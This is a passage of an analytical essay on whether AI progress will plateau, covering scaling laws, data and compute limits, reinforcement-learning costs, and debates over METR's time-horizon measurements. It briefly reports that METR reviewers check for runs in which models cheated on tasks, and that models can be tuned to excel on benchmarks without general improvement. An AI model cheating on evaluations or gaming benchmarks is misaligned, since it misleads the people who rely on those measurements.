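E is extrapolated, not observed directly. The re-estimate used data from the same experiments but raised E by 0.12, which cut the estimated distance between Chinchilla and the asymptote from about 0.23 to 0.16. The formula also becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, fitted to smaller training runs, predicted the loss of larger ones poorly, and that the errors grew with the difference in computation.

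Even an exact value of E would be little evidence about general intelligence, because E is the loss of an *ideal* predictor. Given half of a new mathematical proof, an ideal predictor would continue it as well as the preceding text allows, which is more than most people could do. E therefore does not support the third premise, that the ceiling lies at or below general intelligence.

There may still be a limit to what a model can learn from human writing. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", where models trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity. Such a barrier could rule out AGI as Hassabis defines it, but not Legg's minimal AGI.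 Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier might hold a single system at about the level of AGI, in which case it would not delay AGI.

### How much text is left

Larger models need more text because the best ratio of tokens to weights stays almost constant as computation grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this from the formula, in which a and b are nearly equal. Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio at about 20 tokens per weight. An earlier scaling law recommended using most extra computation on larger models, with only 1.8 times as much text for ten times the computation. The Chinchilla law requires about 3.2 times as much text for the same increase, so developers run out of text sooner.

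Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than is ideal for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the text would run out in 2027 if developers used five times the ideal ratio of text to model size. Meta used about ten times the ideal ratio for one version of its Llama 3 model.

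At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion weights, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ calculations. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that the leading models of 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁶. That leaves room for a 90-fold increase, which would take a little over three years at the recent rate of fourfold growth a year.

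The re-estimated formula suggests that pre-training on human text will run short of possible gains in loss at about the same time as it runs short of text. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term B/D^b falls to about 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. An enormous model trained on all this text would have closed about 93% of the distance between Chinchilla's loss and E, the formula's minimum loss. This figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments used to fit the formula.

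### Chips, power and money

Developers can't buy AI chips much faster than manufacturers make them. The research organisation Epoch AI examines this limit in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the computing power in operation, so their computing power could grow faster than the world's total if they took a larger share. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold.

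This can't continue for long. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep growing at those rates, they will have about 80% within five years. Quadrupling every year after that would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. But it doesn't expect progress to stop. Even with constant spending, companies would add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep developing new models.

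Electricity is growing scarce too. The data centres that OpenAI uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but that no existing industrial facility uses so much power. Developers could avoid drawing that much power at one site by spreading a training run over several.

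Training time is another limit. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading models have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that length in about 2027. They would then need even more chips to maintain the same growth in computation.

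These limits are tighter than they looked two years ago. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. At 20 tokens per weight, that run would need about 800 trillion tokens, nearly three times the estimated stock of human text.

The most pessimistic paper, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so another increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT's launch would take 20 to 25 years. If AGI needs such an increase, it could arrive as late as the asymptotic argument predicts, even if progress has no ceiling.

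But that forecast concerns physical computation, whereas Genewein and colleagues' estimate of tenfold growth a year in effective computation also counts better algorithms. If spending on chips stopped growing, by their figures hardware would still become 1.5 times better each year and algorithms three times more efficient, so effective computation would grow 4.5 times a year. A tenfold increase would then take about 18 months instead of a year. In practice it would probably take longer, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms, but a slowdown to decades would require progress in algorithms to slow sharply as well.

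### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets developers improve models without more human text, but it also has diminishing returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated these returns from OpenAI's chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computation to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning.

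Developers could afford such increases at first because they were spending very little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord judged that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were close. By this estimate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, and a training run that size would use five years of the world's electricity.

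In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axes, and the slopes depend on a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost. In separate, much smaller experiments, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one.

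Those experiments come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find out how a model's success rate on mathematics problems changes during reinforcement learning. Their formula, with some of the letters changed to avoid confusion with the Chinchilla law, is

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^s)

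R is the success rate, R₀ is the rate at the start, and C is the computation used. M is the ceiling, K is the amount of computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the rate rises. The equation gives a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the rest.

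This may be the best evidence that part of AI training follows an asymptotic curve. But the formula applies to a fixed model, data set and method, and the ceiling moved when the team changed them. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other changes that researchers had thought would raise peak performance mainly affected how fast a model approached that peak.

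It is also hard to tell from most training runs whether there is a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that gains from reinforcement learning over a limited range can resemble either a straight line against the logarithm of computation or an S-curve, and only the S-curve has a ceiling.

If reinforcement learning only changed how often models used methods they already had, pre-training would set the limit on what they could do. Cheng and colleagues tested this by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before reinforcement learning and 16 after. The trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these approaches may have been new, and others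 may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

Results are similarly mixed when the model gets many attempts at each problem. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On mathematics, training often lowered that share even as it made the first attempt more reliable.

### Predictions that scaling will stall

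Before these cost estimates appeared, several well-known researchers had predicted that scaling would not be enough. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Most respondents in the AAAI survey agreed.

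Ilya Sutskever's opinion attracted particular attention because the OpenAI co-founder had helped establish scaling as a strategy. On 25 November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the text for pre-training is "very clearly finite" and that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He was also puzzled that models do so well on difficult tests yet make elementary mistakes. A coding model may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. One explanation he offered is that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the tests. The model is then like a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but hasn't become a better programmer in general.

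Three days later Sutskever qualified the claim, saying that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. He and LeCun both think that current methods have a limit, but they reject the asymptotic argument's fourth premise, that nothing will raise the ceiling in time to matter. Both lead companies that are trying to get past the limit, and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to do so.

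They also benefit financially if investors agree that scaling isn't enough, just as the large AI companies benefit if investors think it is. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Progress since November 2025 doesn't settle the question, because developers have changed their methods as well as their scale.

### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens sets out a hard problem and gives the answer in the last token. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%, its loss on that token falls by ln 90, or 4.5, but its average loss over the page falls by only 0.0045. The last hundredfold increase in the table for Chinchilla lowers the loss by nearly four times as much. Such a small improvement could mean that a model goes from almost never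 solving a problem to almost always solving it. It could also come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and people's names, and the scaling law doesn't show which.

Models with lower loss do seem to reason better. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares small models' loss after pre-training with their success on reasoning problems after reinforcement learning. The correlation was between −0.93 and −0.99, and was strongest for the models that received the most reinforcement learning. For the one model size with enough data to estimate a ceiling on performance, lower loss also predicted a higher ceiling. Loss therefore remains a useful guide to ability, but the correlation doesn't establish how much ability each further reduction in loss brings.

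Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation grows tenfold each year. The next table uses three invented formulas for ability, all starting at 1. Each has diminishing returns, meaning that every extra unit of effective computation C adds less ability than the one before.

| Formula for ability | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + log₁₀ C | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | Linear |
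| C^0.1 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | Exponential |
| 2 − C^(−0.1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.87 | Saturating |

Under the second formula, ten times as much computation makes a model only 26% more able, yet ability still doubles every three years. Diminishing returns to computation are therefore compatible with linear, exponential or flattening progress. The asymptotic argument depends on something like the third formula, which describes loss well but may not describe ability.

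Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that scores on many benchmarks have recently risen faster than linearly. They also note that scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges but sometimes fail. More computation alone often does little. Even in chess, a program that blindly searches more moves soon has too many possibilities to check, and most of the gains in chess came from better ways of choosing which moves to examine.

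### Other ways to use computation

Developers can let a trained model work longer on each problem. In OpenAI's chart for o1, this improved scores about twice as steeply as reinforcement learning did. Ord calculates that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which reinforcement learning had trained them to do productively. But a company pays for training once and for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord also objects that longer reasoning gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. That distinction matters less for definitions of AGI based on performance. However, a system that needs enormous amounts of computation could fail the survey definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

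The extra cost may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Part of the trend may be misleading, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

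Computation can also replace some of the missing text. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and may get worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a better method, in which the model uses extra computation to search for good answers and developers train the next version on the best of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in this way, without any human games. The method works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to tasks such as running a company, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was good and nobody has a reliable simulator.

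Better algorithms get more from the same computation. For example, Chinchilla used about as much training computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

In the scaling law, a better algorithm can reduce A and B or increase a and b. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to aim for larger exponents, and noted that theory suggests an exponent of 0.5 for the size term in very simple networks. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.34, halving the size error would take 4 times as many weights instead of 7.7 times as many. No algorithm can lower E for a given body of text. Genewein and colleagues expect better algorithms to get harder to find as the field matures, unless AI takes over enough of the research to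 make up for it.

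## Whether measured progress is levelling off

By November 2026, AI progress had not levelled off on either of two broad measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The most detailed case for a plateau, published that February, implied ceilings that newer models seem to have passed. But the data can't rule out a higher ceiling, and both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

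### How METR estimates a time horizon

Unlike a percentage score, METR's time horizon has no maximum. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first collects self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It then pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

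Next, METR gives the AI model tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half.

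METR estimated that GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These estimates imply a curve with a β of about 0.8, on which GPT-5 would complete about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The actual results did not follow the curve this neatly, since among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

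METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

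### The trend up to November 2026

METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated a doubling time of about 185 days (6.1 months) for 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) for 2025 up to that point. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum GreaterWrong, estimated 4.3 months for models up to GPT-5.2. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

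| Period or data | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 6.1 | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 | 6.5 times |
| Models up to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 | 6.9 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 | 10 times |

The horizon's doubling time has roughly halved, whereas it would get longer if the horizon were approaching a ceiling. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

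The rows of the table come from different versions of the test, because METR replaced some tasks and added longer ones in January 2026, then changed the tasks again in November. METR (2026) warned in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that it couldn't compare growth across the old and new sets over the whole period because it had not retested models from before 2023. The exact pace is therefore uncertain, but going from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months, which is much shorter than seven.

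Another essay on GreaterWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated growth of tenfold a year in early 2026. It predicted slower growth later in 2026 or in 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning is similar. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the prediction period has another year to run.

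### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the fullest statistical argument that the horizon is levelling off. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had rejected this kind of curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

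They then offered an explanation. In their view, the basic ability of language models grew exponentially until larger models and more data became too expensive, and the introduction of written reasoning in late 2024 kept the total rising. Their fuller model multiplies the two:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The horizon h depends on base ability b and reasoning ability r, each of which follows a logistic curve from 0 to 1. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes, and r is zero for models that don't reason. Multiplying the two contributions makes sense if reasoning amplifies what the base model can already do. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

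Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of k logistic curves with the same steepness, spaced evenly in time, grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. Between the two it keeps growing, but more slowly after each inflection. Someone watching only the combined curve could mistake a series of separate improvements, each with its own ceiling, for one exponential trend.

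The next table shows this for three curves with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12. Each curve still far below its ceiling adds about 1 to the product's growth rate.

| Time | Curves yet to reach their inflection point | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.69 |

In this simple form, the theorem implies that the doubling time gets longer at every stage. METR's doubling time has become shorter, so the simple form doesn't describe the last few years. The fuller model is more flexible because reasoning enters only in late 2024 and can speed up growth for a while.

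The argument's most useful implication for people who extrapolate is that, if each method has a ceiling, exponential progress can continue only if researchers keep finding new methods. Ge and colleagues accept that they might, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but point out that nothing guarantees it. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

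### Why the logistic curve fits so well

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and measured horizons. The reported values only make sense if the horizons are in minutes, so the square root of each value gives the curve's typical prediction error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss in minutes |
|---|---|---|
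| Simple logistic | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The logistic curve has the lowest error by a clear margin, but the comparison is biased towards it because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise exactly this error. METR chose its line to minimise the error in the *logarithm* of the horizon, and the three combined models are designed to predict success on individual tasks.

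The choice between fitting a curve to raw minutes and fitting it to their logarithms matters because horizons range from seconds to hours. Suppose a curve is 10% off for two models, one with a horizon of two minutes and one with a horizon of two hours. In raw minutes the errors are 0.2 and 12, and their squares are 0.04 and 144, so the second model counts 3,600 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, both errors count equally. A fit to raw minutes follows the last few models closely and is barely affected by earlier years, so a few months of roughly straight-line growth can put the inflection point in the recent past.

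Fitting logarithms seems better than fitting raw minutes, because METR's uncertainty is proportional to the estimate. For example, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old tasks. An error of that proportion is a few minutes for an early model and many hours for a recent one, so fitting raw minutes gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors.

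The last row of the table also suggests that the errors don't depend only on the shape of the curve. A model with exponential base and reasoning abilities can reproduce a simple exponential if the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero. It should then fit the data about as well as METR's line, yet its error is more than eight times as large. The difference must come largely from how the team fitted each model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they calculated all the errors on the same data they used for fitting.

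### Testing the predicted ceilings

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling for their simple curve, but METR's results are enough to estimate it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is 6 June 2025. The models tested on either side of that date were OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Even if the fitted curve were ten minutes above that line, the ceiling would be below four hours.

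Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed 3.4 hours, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, and used the original tasks, so a change of tasks can't explain it. That estimate was very uncertain, but METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even the bottom of this interval is well above 3.4 hours.

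In the fuller model, reasoning ability reaches half its maximum on 6 June 2026. Base ability, by then 18 months past its inflection point, should be near its maximum, so the formula allows the horizon to rise to at most about twice its value on that date. Ge and colleagues' forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026. With a seven-month doubling, that trend would reach about five hours in July if it started from one hour in March 2025, or nearly seven if it started from GPT-5's result. The model's ceiling would therefore be roughly 10 to 14 hours.

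The table compares these ceilings with two exponential forecasts that start from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025.

| Forecast or result | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple logistic curve | 3.4 hours at most |
| Seven-month doubling | about 10 hours |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 10 to 14 hours at most |
| 4.3-month doubling | about 27 hours |
| METR's result on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

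The exact match in the last two rows is partly luck. Starting from Opus 4.5 instead would give more than 30 hours, and the 4.3-month figure comes from a reanalysis that used some models released after GPT-5. Still, the simple logistic curve has clearly failed. It could be right only if METR's new tasks exaggerated horizons about eightfold.

The evidence against the fuller model is weaker. METR's newest horizons could be too high by a factor of two or so, and correcting an error of that size would bring 27 hours back below the model's ceiling. Only a few months have passed since July 2026, and a doubling time averaged over a longer period could hide a very recent slowdown. But the model also failed to predict the first half of 2026, when the horizon doubled much faster than every seven months. If a new method caused the faster growth, Ge and colleagues could add a third logistic curve and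 keep their general idea. This flexibility makes the idea hard to refute, and nobody can use it to date a plateau without knowing which methods are still to come.

The forecasts of Cotra, who now works at METR, show how difficult it is to predict even one year ahead. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The November result of 27 hours was close to her original median, although it was measured on harder tasks.

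### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

METR objects that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early, nearly exponential part, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra shows how large the problem is. Let x be the exponential curve that a logistic curve follows at the start, and L the ceiling. The logistic curve is then

h = x / (1 + x/L)

which rearranges to h/x = 1 − h/L. The shortfall from pure exponential growth is therefore always equal to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is 1% below the exponential. At 10%, it is 10% below.

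Suppose the true ceiling is 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A 27-hour horizon would then be only 1% lower than it would be with no ceiling. METR's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so no statistical method could detect a 1% difference in them. Even at the inflection point, the logistic curve is only a factor of two below the exponential.

The growth rate is more informative when there are enough models to measure it. By the inflection point, at half the ceiling, the doubling time is twice as long as it was at the start, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to 7.2. METR has seen no such slowdown. If growth is undiminished at 27 hours, the ceiling must be above 54 hours. That is less than a week and a half of work, and many jobs include projects that last months, so the trend doesn't refute the claim that AI will level off below human ability.

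*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion by fitting several curves to the same results. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, with a random amount added because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard.

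The author then tried four models of how ability changes over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic curve to growth that keeps speeding up. A power law can produce either pattern or slowing growth, while the fourth curve levels off at a ceiling. All four predicted results held out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts of when the horizon will reach one month and 125 years differed widely.

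| Curve for ability | One month, central estimate | 125 years, central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The data in this analysis are consistent with both a curve on which a machine can do a century's work by the early 2030s and one on which it can never do a month's work. Forecasters who prefer one curve need to support it with evidence beyond the fit, such as knowledge about algorithms, chips or training data.

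Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the analysis left out models from before the new task set, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole record since 2019. When the author added the older models, the four curves still fit almost equally well. All four fit poorly around a bend near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, when growth became faster, as any smooth curve would. The bend suggests that future changes of pace could also come without warning.

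### Objections to the human times and error margins

Critics have also questioned whether the horizon measures anything meaningful. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised METR's care in designing the tasks but rejected the use of human time as a measure of difficulty. A job can take people a long time because it is tedious, and a quick one can be hard for a machine. The reanalysis partly supports this objection, since it found that tasks of the same length varied greatly in difficulty for AI. The objection makes it hard to say what a 27-hour horizon means in practice, but human time does predict AI success on average, and models now complete many tasks that earlier models couldn't.

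In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Witkin objected that METR had timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its staff's peers. METR says that most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are not a random sample of programmers, and slower testers would have produced longer task times and therefore longer horizons. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert on the job, because its testers know much less about each task than a professional who already works on the project. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

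Measured human completion times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In the set METR introduced in January 2026, it had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. A statistician who works with METR, replying to the GreaterWrong reanalysis, recalled that for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. Measuring is expensive, since two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

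ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these problems matter by including the uncertainty in human times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the human attempts that failed would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

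Most of the objections therefore concern how long the measured horizons are more than how fast they are growing. If every horizon were overstated tenfold, AI would need another 3.3 doublings to reach a given length, which would take about a year at the current pace. That delay would matter for a prediction of AGI in 2028, but it would hardly affect the claim that AGI is decades away.

The reanalysis also alleged an error of roughly this size: METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long because METR ignored how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation, since it is fitted to the results of all tasks, easy and hard. The author then withdrew the description of METR's method but kept the lower estimates. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the author's was about five. The statistician's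 version gave horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, so analysts using much the same data disagree widely at this level of reliability.

Very capable models are also hard to measure, because a test can't give a precise horizon for a model that completes nearly every task in it. In April 2026, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete, and by May METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. METR extended the range in November with new tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance is becoming a less useful yardstick. If the chart stops rising, readers will have to check whether the models or the tasks have reached their limit.

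### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Models can be compared if they share some benchmarks, even if they were not all tested on the same set. When the best models get nearly everything right on older benchmarks, harder ones are used to distinguish between them, so the index has no fixed maximum.

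Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version, the rise since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have also been improving faster on that company's own version, at what METR estimates is 1.9 times the earlier rate.

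None of these figures suggests a plateau. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By this rule, a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and a rise of 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's own estimates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested, and a model that is good at programming will do well on both measures.

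Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that it ran without external tools. Developers have given that kind of work less attention in reinforcement learning, so the acceleration may be confined to work that is easy to check automatically. The same could be true of much of the progress in METR's chart. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

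### Work that is harder to score

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs. Witkin quotes its list of differences, which notes that the tasks have automatic scoring, no need to deal with other agents, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result rather than relying on an automatic check. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

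The November update added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single point in time, so they can't show a plateau. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

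Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A model can therefore score high on the index and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

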